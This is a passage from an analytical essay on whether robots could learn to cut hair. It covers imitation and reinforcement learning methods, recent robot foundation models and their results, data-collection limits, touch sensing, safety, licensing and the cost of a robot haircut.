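A robot can't use a recording of a barber directly, because its arms have different joints and its gripper isn't a hand. Engineers have to turn recordings into a policy, and by 2026 several leading companies were doing this in roughly the same way, by collecting demonstrations, training a large network to copy them, and then letting the robot practise. Robots trained this way have folded laundry and made espresso for hours. The published haircutting robots don't appear to have used the method, so the evidence for how far it can go comes from other manual work.

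### Copying demonstrations

The most direct demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while it records. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, compares it to puppetry in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). The trainer makes the robot fold a towel many times, and each attempt yields a few minutes of video and the exact position of every motor throughout.

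Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce those recorded actions. Let $o_t$ be what the robot observes at time $t$ (camera images and joint positions), $\ell$ the written instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the demonstrator's next $H$ actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

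Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded actions, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the dataset. The loss is low when the policy assigns high probability to the demonstrator's actions.

A simpler version has the network output a single action and penalises its squared distance from the recorded one. This goes wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators pass a comb to the left of an ear and half to the right, the network learns the average path, which goes through the ear.

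Many recent policies avoid this with flow matching. During training, the software mixes the recorded actions $a$ with random noise $\omega$, and the network $f_\theta$ learns to predict the difference between them by minimising

$$\left\| \omega - a - f_\theta \right\|^2$$

To generate a movement, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts in small steps until the movement is usable. Depending on the noise, the movement can pass to the left or right of the ear, but it seldom runs into it.

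The policy predicts a short sequence of actions, or chunk, so that it doesn't have to decide on each action separately. At 50 commands a second, a 45-minute haircut takes 135,000 commands. If each chunk lasted a second, the robot would make 2,700 decisions.

The disadvantage is that the robot responds late. If it carries out half a second of movement before using a new image, a head turning at 0.2 m/s moves 100 mm before the robot can adjust. Robots therefore often carry out only the first part of a chunk before predicting a new one, according to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues).

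### Starting from a model that knows what a comb is

A network trained only on robot demonstrations has to learn what a comb looks like as well as how to move one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a network already trained on images and text from the web, which developers then train further to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

π0.7, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, has the usual design. It has about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text, and another 860 million form an "action expert" that produces the movements. A separate copy of the model can break a job such as cleaning a kitchen into smaller instructions, like opening the fridge door.

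The developers also wanted to use bad demonstrations, since those are plentiful. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model learns from all the recordings, and when it controls the robot, it is told to make a fast, high-quality attempt. It can also receive a generated picture of what the scene should look like a moment later. Such pictures would suit haircutting, because an instruction like "cut the next section" doesn't specify the angle of the fingers or how much hair to hold.

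Web data helps a robot recognise a fringe and understand a request to shorten it. But web pages rarely record how a hand moves, let alone how hard it pulls.

### Why copying breaks down and practice helps

In $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues write that a policy trained by imitation can be no better than its demonstrations, and that its errors compound. For the second problem, they cite 2011 work by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell.

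Errors compound because demonstrations mostly cover situations that a competent person gets into. A small slip puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its next action is less accurate and leads to an even less familiar one.

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, so every later step is wrong too. It gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the errors. If the policy recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Real policies fall somewhere in between, but a robot doing a task as long as a haircut needs to be able to recover.

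One remedy is for a person to watch the robot work and take over when it goes wrong. These corrections become training data for the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. Amin and colleagues find this useful for large mistakes, but it does less for speed and finer details, partly because even experts intervene inconsistently.

Their model therefore also learns from its own attempts, through a form of reinforcement learning called RECAP. The robot tries the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step costs one point and a failure costs many more, so the best score comes from finishing quickly. A second network learns to estimate the future score $V(o)$ from any situation, which in a successful attempt is simply minus the number of steps still to go. The value of a sequence of $N$ actions, its advantage, is then

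$$A = V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t) - N$$

Suppose the network estimates that 400 steps remain. The robot works for 50 steps, and the estimate falls to 300. The advantage is $-300 + 400 - 50 = +50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it had snagged something and the estimate had risen to 420, the advantage would be −70.

RECAP labels actions as positive or negative depending on whether their advantage exceeds a threshold, and counts all human corrections as positive. The policy trains on both positive and negative actions, with the label included in its text input. When deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it imitates the better parts of its own experience.

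Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and mixed laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except mixed laundry. In a separate test, the robot kept mistakenly folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each raised its success rate to 97%, with no human corrections.

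The amount of practice was modest. For assembling boxes, each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with a person ready to intervene. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but was double the starting figure after the second. Two rounds of that size would take 1,920 haircuts. At 45 minutes each, ten robots working eight hours a day could finish in 18 days, which would be feasible for a company if it used mannequins. Somebody would still have to fit 1,920 wigs and judge the results, and the robots couldn't learn how customers flinch by practicing on mannequins.

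Robots could practise in simulation instead of on wigs. This works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, and it controlled real robots without further training. Goldberg says simulation is notoriously unreliable for manipulation, which depends on friction and on tiny changes in how surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation can still help with some manipulation, since Zhao and colleagues' wig-styling robot learned from simulated hair, but that robot didn't cut hair.

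### What the newest robots can do

Physical Intelligence has been trying to get robots to work in unfamiliar places since *π0.5* (2025), which it presented as a model with "open-world generalization". By November 2025, its robots had made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

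The company claims that π0.7, a single general model, matches its specialist models trained through practice on tasks such as making espresso. π0.7 also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never trained on laundry. It did about as well as expert teleoperators on their first attempts with that robot, a fair but not very demanding comparison. A person coached it in words through an entirely new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team could then use that coaching to train the part of the system that issues instructions.

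Generalist, another robotics company, has focused on reliability and speed. In April 2026, it reported that its GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. Its previous model averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a version without general training averaged 19%. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier systems. It needed only about an hour of data from the robot for each task.

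Generalist gives no trial counts for those percentages, but it reports long runs without human intervention, including 86 T-shirts, more than 200 vacuums and more than 1,800 packed blocks. A robot that succeeds on exactly 99% of attempts would complete 200 in a row only about 13% of the time. So either the company chose a good run to report, the robot was more than 99% reliable, or some attempts failed without anybody stepping in. If all 1,800 blocks were packed correctly, the failure rate for blocks is probably below 1 in 600. That is impressive for a robot, but reliable haircuts would need no more than about one permanent mistake in 7,800 cuts.

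Generalist's August 2026 model is more relevant to haircuts because it learns quickly. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that after seeing one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of wallets. Its success rate was 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations. A model trained to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush also improvised, using a banana when it had no brush.

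Improvisation is riskier near someone's ear, and Generalist itself says that such behaviour can be a liability. The model's memory also covers only 30 seconds. A robot barber could see some of its earlier work in the hair, but it would need another way to store what the customer asked for.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's own VLA. Google DeepMind (2026) says the successor, Gemini Robotics 2, can make a humanoid walk, crouch and tidy a room, and adapts to a new robot body in a few hours. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) adds that the model can control a five-fingered hand with 22 separate directions of movement. Such a hand might be able to hold a section of hair between two fingers, which an ordinary gripper can't do.

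Results on unfamiliar tasks are much weaker. NVIDIA, which supplies technology to the robotics company Skild AI, reports that Skild's S1 model learns long tasks, such as potting a plant, from a single video. S1 succeeded at about 66% of the steps in new tasks, compared with 9% for a similar system. At that rate, it would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time if every step had to work on the first try and failures were independent. S1 can recover from errors, so its actual completion rate should be higher.

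LiberAI (2026) published the most informative test, because it included many failures. The company asked GPT-6 to propose 60 tasks and tried each ten times, without training its Liber-0 model on robot demonstrations of any of them. Liber-0 succeeded in 63.5% of the trials that involved picking things up and putting them down, but only 10.5% of those in the hardest group, which included long tasks.

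| System | Preparation for the task | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About an hour of robot data | Boxes, phones, vacuums | 99% |
| $\pi^*_{0.6}$ | Demonstrations and practice | Espresso, T-shirts | Over 90% |
| GEN-1.5 | Five minutes of demonstrations | Ten short tasks | 83% |
| Skild S1 | One video | New multi-step tasks | 66% of steps |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration | Ten short tasks | 59% |
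| Liber-0 | No robot demonstrations | 60 tasks | 36% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the companies. But robots in 2026 do well on tasks they have been prepared for and badly on long tasks they haven't. To give good haircuts, they would have to be prepared specifically for haircutting.

All these figures come from the developers or their partners, who chose the tasks and often the videos. It should get easier for outsiders to test the models. Physical Intelligence and Generalist opened waitlists on 13 October 2026 for other people to run their models through an online interface, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Before that, people usually needed a partnership to get access. Google DeepMind still limits *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) to trusted testers.

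### What a scaling law for robots would say

In language models, prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. If robots followed a similar curve, a company could calculate how much data it needed before collecting it.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, claims to have found one:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

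$D$ is the number of recorded movements in the general training data. $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next action on a particular task after also training on that task. The constants $D_c$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve.

Halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, which is four times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.1. Generalist doesn't state its value of $\alpha$, so outsiders can't tell how much more data a given improvement would take.

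The experiments behind the curve are still useful. Generalist trained models on different amounts of general data and trained each on 16 sets of tasks. More general data reduced the prediction error on all 16. It also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators didn't know which model was running. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

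A robot with a low prediction error can still give a bad haircut. If it goes badly wrong for one second of a 45-minute cut, only 50 of its 135,000 commands are affected, so the average error may barely change. Other errors are harmless, such as predicting that a barber will start on the right when he starts on the left. The formula implies that enough data would bring the error down to zero, but that can't hold forever, because no amount of data would let a model predict every free choice a person makes. Generalist says it doesn't yet see where improvement will level off.

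The law also doesn't account for some data being more useful than others. Generalist itself concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published comparison of eight datasets is weak support, since errors on dexterous tasks differ by less than 5% across them. More strikingly, LiberAI found that training on 10,000 hours of recordings from its sensor gloves worked better than training on 2 million hours of web video. At those amounts and on LiberAI's tests, an hour of glove recordings was therefore more useful than 200 hours of video.

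### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg accepts that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but asks how long collecting it will take. He starts with the text and images used to train large vision-language models, which he says would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. He cites a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion to years and doesn't show the arithmetic.

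Text alone is enough to reconstruct a rough version of the estimate. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a token averages three quarters of a word. That makes about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, about 89,000 years to read.

Goldberg put the largest reported set of teleoperated robot data at about one year of recordings, which many robots and people had collected in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to collect as much data as a language model is trained on.

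The rate was out of date within months. In November 2025, Generalist reported 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, it would collect 59 years of data per year and close the gap in about 1,700 years. By April 2026, the company had half a million hours. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements, and Nature Will (2026) claims over a million hours of first-person human recordings.

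Goldberg could reply that much of this isn't robot data. He counts only video combined with a robot's motion commands, and Generalist's general training uses recordings of people wearing cheap devices, with no robots involved. But GEN-1 needed only an hour of robot data per task beyond those recordings. If robots can learn most of what they need from human recordings, Goldberg's definition excludes data that might close the gap.

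He is more convincing about ordinary video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering precise three-dimensional hand movements from flat images is very hard. LiberAI's comparison of gloves with web video supports him. Even a perfect method applied to all of YouTube would cover only about a third of the gap. But Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robots get better at learning from human video as their models grow.

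Generated video is another possible source of training data. For NVIDIA's *DreamGen* (2025), researchers trained a video generator to produce footage of a robot at work, then used that footage as training data. A humanoid then performed 22 new behaviours, although its only teleoperated data came from one pick-and-place task. This adds variety, but a video generator can show hair moving convincingly without getting the forces right.

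Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already earning money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, builds package-sorting machines that combine learned models with conventional engineering. The machines collected 22 years of robot data in four years, and human operators helped when a machine dropped something. The data improve the machines, and better machines attract more customers, a cycle Goldberg calls a data flywheel.

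The potential of working robots is easy to underestimate, because it depends on the size of the fleet. If $N$ robots each work $h$ hours a year, they collect $Nh/8{,}760$ robot-years of data annually:

| Fleet | Robot-years collected annually | Time to reach 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots, 2,000 hours each | 2,280 | 44 years |
| 10,000 robots, day and night | 10,000 | 10 years |
| 100,000 robots, 2,000 hours each | 22,800 | 4.4 years |
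| 1,000,000 robots, 2,000 hours each | 228,000 | About 5 months |

A growing fleet collects more data than its starting size suggests. If it began with 10,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year and doubled in size every year, its total would pass 100,000 robot-years during the sixth year. So "100,000 years" describes how little data robots had in 2025, but it's a poor forecast of when they will have enough. The harder part is finding customers for the first hundred thousand robots before the robots are good at much. Goldberg, who repeated his argument in an interview with Jim Euchner in January 2026, would start robots in narrow jobs and expand from there.

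It's also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data. The comparison equates an hour of reading with an hour of robot work, although the robot's hour contains several video streams and 180,000 motor commands, many of them nearly identical. A robot barber also needs a much smaller range of skills than a language model, which learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its data.

### Why warehouse work may not teach haircutting

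A million warehouse robots could collect enough data to close the gap and still do little to help a robot learn to cut hair. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages over those 22 years of data, repeating one short movement about every seven seconds. By the ten-millionth package, they were probably learning very little about handling packages, and even less that would help with cutting hair.

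Packages are also physically easier to handle than hair. A package keeps roughly the same shape when a gripper lifts it, while hair shifts when touched and customers turn their heads. An operator can usually deal with a dropped package in a few seconds, so the company can tolerate a few drops an hour and learn from them. A robot barber's most valuable training data would come from mistakes that nobody wants to make on customers.

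Judging success is another problem. A machine can check whether a package reached the right bin. RECAP needs someone to say whether each attempt succeeded, and for a haircut that single judgment would cover several hundred cuts. The network might learn which cut caused a bad result, but it would need many haircuts. Judging each section of hair separately would help, but it would take up a barber's time.

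Some skill should still transfer. Generalist's general training data, which come from homes, bakeries, laundromats, factories and warehouses, improved performance on every set of tasks the company measured. Handling cloth probably teaches a robot more about hair than stacking boxes does. But LiberAI's 10.5% on its hardest tasks suggests that this kind of transfer gives a robot little more than a starting point.

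If that starting point is good enough, a robot would need little additional haircut data. Generalist's best GEN-0 models used the full general dataset and about 550 hours of data on the task itself. For haircuts, 550 hours is about 730 cuts at 45 minutes each. One barber could record them in about four months, and a company could hire 50 barbers to cover more kinds of hair. But no amount of this video would capture the barber's sense of touch.

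## Hands, touch, safety and cost

A barber can feel a tangle before the comb sticks and feel when a section of hair is taut. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots won't learn this kind of skill from video. He argued that human skill depends on touch, which video can't supply and which is mostly missing from the data that companies use to train robots.

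Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them to factories. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why he bothers. He therefore has a stake in whether humanoids succeed.

### How much skill depends on touch

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and tension.

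Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She fails many times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

But she does light it. She had also lost her sense of touch just before the second film, after relying on it all her life, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn other ways of working from the start. One of Brooks's readers mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can pick the right object out of a bag without looking.

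So people can do useful work with their hands without a sense of touch, but they are slower and can't do much out of sight. Both limits matter in a barbershop, because the barber's fingers hide the hair they are holding, and a 45-minute haircut that took four times as long would last three hours.

### What the training data contain

In 2025, Tesla was shifting to recording its workers with five cameras on helmets and backpacks, and Figure, another humanoid robot company, planned to train its robots on first-person video of people. The San Jose barber's cameras record the same kind of data. According to Brooks, teleoperation isn't much better, because operators get little or no feedback about force.

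He also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that people already knew how to record. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. But nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

A reader objected that sceptics once said much the same about language models, claiming they couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. I don't think this comparison much supports optimism about robots, because text is a complete record of what a language model has to produce, while a video of a haircut doesn't record the forces a robot has to apply.

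But Brooks's description of the industry is already out of date. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes adding force feedback to its robot's inputs as "a basic sense of touch". Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* claims that the company's newer fingertips detect three grams and that its latest policies use them along with palm cameras. Brooks praises an MIT device in which a robot hand sits about 10 cm from the wearer's hand and copies its movements. Touch sensors on the robot hand record tactile data while the wearer decides what to do.

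He is still right that touch data has no common format. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of work up to November 2026, found limited evidence that what a robot learns with one kind of touch sensor carries over to another. A company could record thousands of haircuts with sensor gloves and then find that the recordings don't work with next year's robot fingers.

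### What cameras can do instead

The best evidence against Brooks comes from a challenge set by his colleague Benjie Holson. In September 2025, Holson proposed 15 household tasks for humanoids, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. The tasks were meant to be too hard for robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them using cameras alone, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

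Holson explains that a camera on the wrist lets a robot "kind of see forces". The camera shows the robot's rubber fingers bending, or the knife pressing into the bread, and the robot infers how hard it is pushing. Holson had expected home robots to be at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, although most tasks needed under nine hours of new data and the company didn't try to maximise reliability. A version of the system without general robot training completed no tasks. The successes show that a robot can do these tasks without a sense of touch, but not that it can do them reliably.

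Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, ran a more direct comparison at the Toyota Research Institute. They trained the same kind of policy on the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, and varied only what the robot could sense. It always had a camera on the scene and one giving a first-person view. Each figure below comes from 60 attempts:

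| Task | Neither touch nor wrist camera | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

The robot did better with touch than with a wrist camera on all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be due to chance. When the robot only had to place a rigid block it could see, it succeeded 60% of the time with or without touch.

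The whiteboard results also support Holson. Among attempts in which the robot picked up the eraser, it finished wiping in 13 of 23 with neither touch nor a wrist camera, 43 of 48 with touch, and 28 of 31 with a wrist camera. Once the robot was holding the eraser, a wrist camera helped about as much as touch.

Yang and colleagues used one robot, one type of sensor and a small network. Physical Intelligence used a much larger model with general training. That may be how its robots managed without touch, but cameras can't capture what is inside an opaque bag, however large the model is.

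Touch may also be more useful in training than in the finished robot. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained with touch and a second, camera-only policy trained to imitate it. On four real tasks, the second policy succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a camera-only policy trained without such a teacher. This supports Brooks on the value of touch data, but it also means a robot barber might not need delicate touch sensors in the shop.

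Robots need an effective way to use touch data as well as the sensors to collect it. *SimpleTouch* (2026) compares ways of feeding touch into a policy, using the same 50 demonstrations per task. The best method averaged 77.5% across six tasks. It had no general training on touch, and the next best method without such training averaged 45.2%.

Brooks's claim about video is therefore too strong for contact that a camera can see. It is more plausible for combing and lifting hair, where the hair hides the comb. The most relevant result is still from Hu and colleagues, whose robot stroked hair clearly better when it could correct its movements by touch.

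### Robot hands compared with human hands

Robot hands improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, and their prices fell even faster. The robot figures below come mainly from Pei's survey, and many of them started as manufacturers' claims:

| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Independently controlled joints | Over 20 | 6 to 22 on most commercial models |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 283 sensing points on one research hand |
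| Force | Feels slight slipping | Errors below 0.2 newtons on one hand |
| Durability | Heals | 10,000 cycles in one test, over 300,000 grasps claimed |
| Price | | About $930 to over $100,000 |

The number of joints is no longer the main problem with robot hands. A hand with 22 joints costs about $6,500. Xiaomi, which makes its own robot hand, reports that hands with 17 to 21 joints grasped objects more reliably than simpler ones, but that the benefit of adding joints shrank beyond 23. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) notes that the best robot hands match the human hand in fingers and joints but lack its flexibility and softness.

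Robots' sense of touch is much coarser than people's, but in some respects it may be good enough for hair. Each pad on Yang and colleagues' gripper has 512 sensing points, about half the number of receptors in a human fingertip. An error of 0.2 newtons is small compared with the forces of a few newtons that combing robots have applied to wigs. The sensors mainly lack the variety of human touch, which includes sensing vibration and the stretching of skin.

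Durability looks worse. If a robot grips hair 400 times per haircut, a hand that lasts 300,000 grips wears out after 750 haircuts, or 75 days at ten haircuts a day. The hand tested for 10,000 cycles did not fail, so it may last much longer than the 25 haircuts that test represents. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

Tendons, which pull a robot hand's fingers from motors in the forearm, keep the hand light but stretch and need adjusting. Rigid linkages can last longer and are easier to maintain, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025). Putting a motor at each joint makes a hand bulkier but simpler to repair. *ISyHand* (2025) describes a hand of this type that costs about $2,000.

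A robot barber can avoid much of this by not having human hands. Scissors have holes for human fingers, but a robot could use motor-driven blades bolted to its arm. Its other arm could use a two-fingered gripper like Yoo and colleagues', which has held people's hair comfortably and whose parts cost $375. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says robots with simple grippers could have been chopping vegetables years ago if they had been intelligent enough.

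### The teleoperation test

Having a skilled barber control the robot would test Hausman's claim for haircuts. If the barber gives a good haircut, the robot's body is good enough and its policy needs work. If the barber can't, the body or the interface is the problem, and a better policy may not help.

In Holson's challenge, Physical Intelligence's robot had a gripper too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it could not have turned the sleeve the right way out under any control policy.

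A failed teleoperated haircut is harder to interpret than a successful one, because teleoperation handicaps the barber. The TeleHairing robot lagged behind its operator by up to 190 milliseconds, whereas Communications of the ACM puts the control cycle of a dexterous hand at roughly 1 to 5 milliseconds. *In good hands* gives the example of stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table, which requires a response within milliseconds. Software on the robot can respond that quickly, but a remote barber can't.

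The other handicap is the lack of touch. A barber who can't feel the hair may work as slowly as the woman with the match, or pull too hard. A robot with wrist cameras and thousands of practice haircuts might learn to manage without touch, even if a barber operating it for the first time can't.

A series of trials on mannequins could separate these causes by adding one handicap at a time:

| How the barber works | What a bad haircut would point to |
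|---|---|
| By hand, seeing only the robot's camera images | The cameras |
| By hand, in gloves that block most touch | Missing touch |
| Holding the robot's gripper and blades directly | The tools |
| Steering the robot from beside the chair | The arms or the controls |
| Steering the robot from another city | The delay |

The remote barber should get plenty of practice first, and other barbers should judge the haircuts without knowing how they were done. The results should include the time taken. An excellent haircut that takes three hours would show that the robot's body is capable of the cut, but it would be too slow to support a business.

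Intelligent Automation's remote-controlled buzz cut suggests that an ordinary arm is good enough for step 1, but neither it nor TeleHairing used scissors. A test with scissors would be cheap compared with training a policy, and if it worked, the recordings would be useful training data.

Remote-controlled robots do very little of the world's manual work, even though many people would operate them for low wages. This is some indirect evidence that robot bodies aren't good enough yet, because if they were, somebody should be making money this way. Expensive robots and slow connections could also explain it, so I'd give this much less weight than a proper test. More evidence may come soon, because the humanoid companies' plans for working in homes all involve a remote operator (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

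### From a prototype to a paying client

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, which rules out a haircut. These robots balance with powerful motors, and their legs can swing hard when they fall. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its weight by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy its motors supply rises at least eightfold. Its body also falls from twice the height, so the fall releases about sixteen times as much energy.

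Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but cutting the power to a balancing robot may make it fall on someone. Bolting the robot to the floor solves this, and a barber doesn't need to walk far. In an emergency stop, the fixed robot's arms should lock so they don't drop onto the customer, and its gripper should open to release their hair.

Moving faster shortens the haircut but makes a collision more dangerous. Suppose each of 400 cuts requires half a metre of movement. At TeleHairing's limit of 0.05 m/s, the robot would spend 67 minutes moving. At 0.25 m/s, it would spend 13 minutes, but the arm would have 25 times as much kinetic energy in a collision. The sensible compromise is to move slowly near the head and faster away from it.

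Limits on force don't work well for blades, because a blade concentrates force on a small area. A force of 2 newtons is gentle from a padded fingertip with an area of one square centimetre, but from a scissor point of a tenth of a square millimetre it produces a thousand times the pressure. The builder therefore can't rely on the robot detecting contact in time, and has to keep the blade away from the skin with a guard, blunt tips or a shield over the ear.

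The main international standard for robots that work closely with people is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robots: mobile servants, robots that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. A robot barber with scissors doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, though a revision broadens the standard to service robots. Following a standard like this means listing the ways the machine could hurt someone, reducing each risk and checking that the measures work, but compliance doesn't certify the quality of the haircut.

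Somebody also has to pay for injuries. If the robot cuts an ear, the customer might blame the shop, the manufacturer or a remote operator, and an insurer will want to know which is liable before setting a price. If an injury cost $20,000 on average, one injury per 10,000 haircuts would add $2 to each haircut, while one per 1,000 would add $20, which would probably ruin the business.

Licensing could also be an obstacle. US states license individual barbers, who qualify through training and exams, and a robot can't get a license. A state could treat the robot as a licensed barber's tool, which would fit Li's proposal of one barber supervising about five robots. But the attendant would then have to be a licensed barber, and the law might have to change before a robot could work alone.

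### The price of a haircut

The basic cost of a robot haircut is

$$C = \frac{P}{N} + \frac{M}{n} + \frac{wT}{R}$$

Here $P$ is the price of the machine and $N$ the number of haircuts it gives in its lifetime. $M$ is the yearly maintenance cost and $n$ the number of haircuts per year. The attendant earns $w$ an hour and looks after $R$ robots, and each haircut takes $T$ hours.

The prices below are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter. Each machine lasts five years, works 300 days a year and needs annual maintenance costing 10% of its price. The booth gives 30 clipper cuts a day at 15 minutes each, the speed of Byron Knoll's home-built robot. The other two machines each give ten 45-minute scissors cuts a day. The attendant earns $20 an hour and looks after five machines. The humanoid's two hands cost $6,500 each and last 750 haircuts.

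| Cost per haircut | Clipper booth ($15,000) | Two fixed arms ($50,000) | Humanoid ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $0.33 | $3.33 | $6.67 |
| Maintenance | $0.17 | $1.67 | $3.33 |
| Replacement hands | None | None | $17.33 |
| Attendant | $1.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $1.50 | $8.00 | $30.33 |
| Total with one attendant per machine | $5.50 | $20.00 | $42.33 |

A barber earning the same $20 an hour would cost $15 for a 45-minute scissors cut and $5 for a 15-minute clipper cut. A local wage from official statistics can replace the $20, but tips and self-employment make barbers' incomes hard to measure. Rent, insurance and the cost of developing the robot are extra.

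None of the three machines is cheaper than the barber if each needs its own attendant, but the booth and the fixed arms are much cheaper if one attendant covers five. So at least for those two, how often a person has to step in matters more than the price of the robot.

The humanoid's cost depends most on its hands. Cutting the robot's price from $100,000 to $30,000 would lower the total to $23.33, which is still more than the barber costs. Making the hands last ten times as long would lower the total to $14.73 without any change in price.

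The booth's cost per haircut also depends on how many customers it gets. With five a day instead of 30, the machine and its maintenance cost $3 per haircut. If the attendant is still on duty all day, that adds another $6, for a total of $9, well above the barber's $5.

### When a booth beats a humanoid

The case for humanoids is that one machine can do many jobs, so a fair comparison should count only part of its cost toward haircuts. Suppose the $100,000 humanoid does other useful work between haircuts. At 7.5 hours of work a day, the machine and its maintenance cost about $13.33 an hour, or $3.33 for a 15-minute clipper cut. Holding clippers doesn't involve hundreds of grips, so wear on the hands adds little to the cost.

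The booth's machine and maintenance cost $4,500 a year however many people use it, or $15 a day, so it is cheaper than the humanoid only if it gets at least five customers a day. A booth in a busy station could easily get that many. A care home with two haircuts a day would do better with a humanoid that also cleans, if it's safe to stand next to.

For scissors cuts, the humanoid's main competitor is the pair of fixed arms, which cost half as much in this example, can't fall over and can use tools made for the job. A shop that cuts hair all day has little reason to pay more for a robot that can walk.

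## Past forecasts of manual work and how they turned out

Few people have predicted when robots will cut hair, but for more than a decade forecasters have predicted when they will do other manual jobs. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks them when AI will be able to do various things. The first two surveys drew on two conferences, and later ones on six conferences and journals.

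| Answers collected | People | Response rate | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
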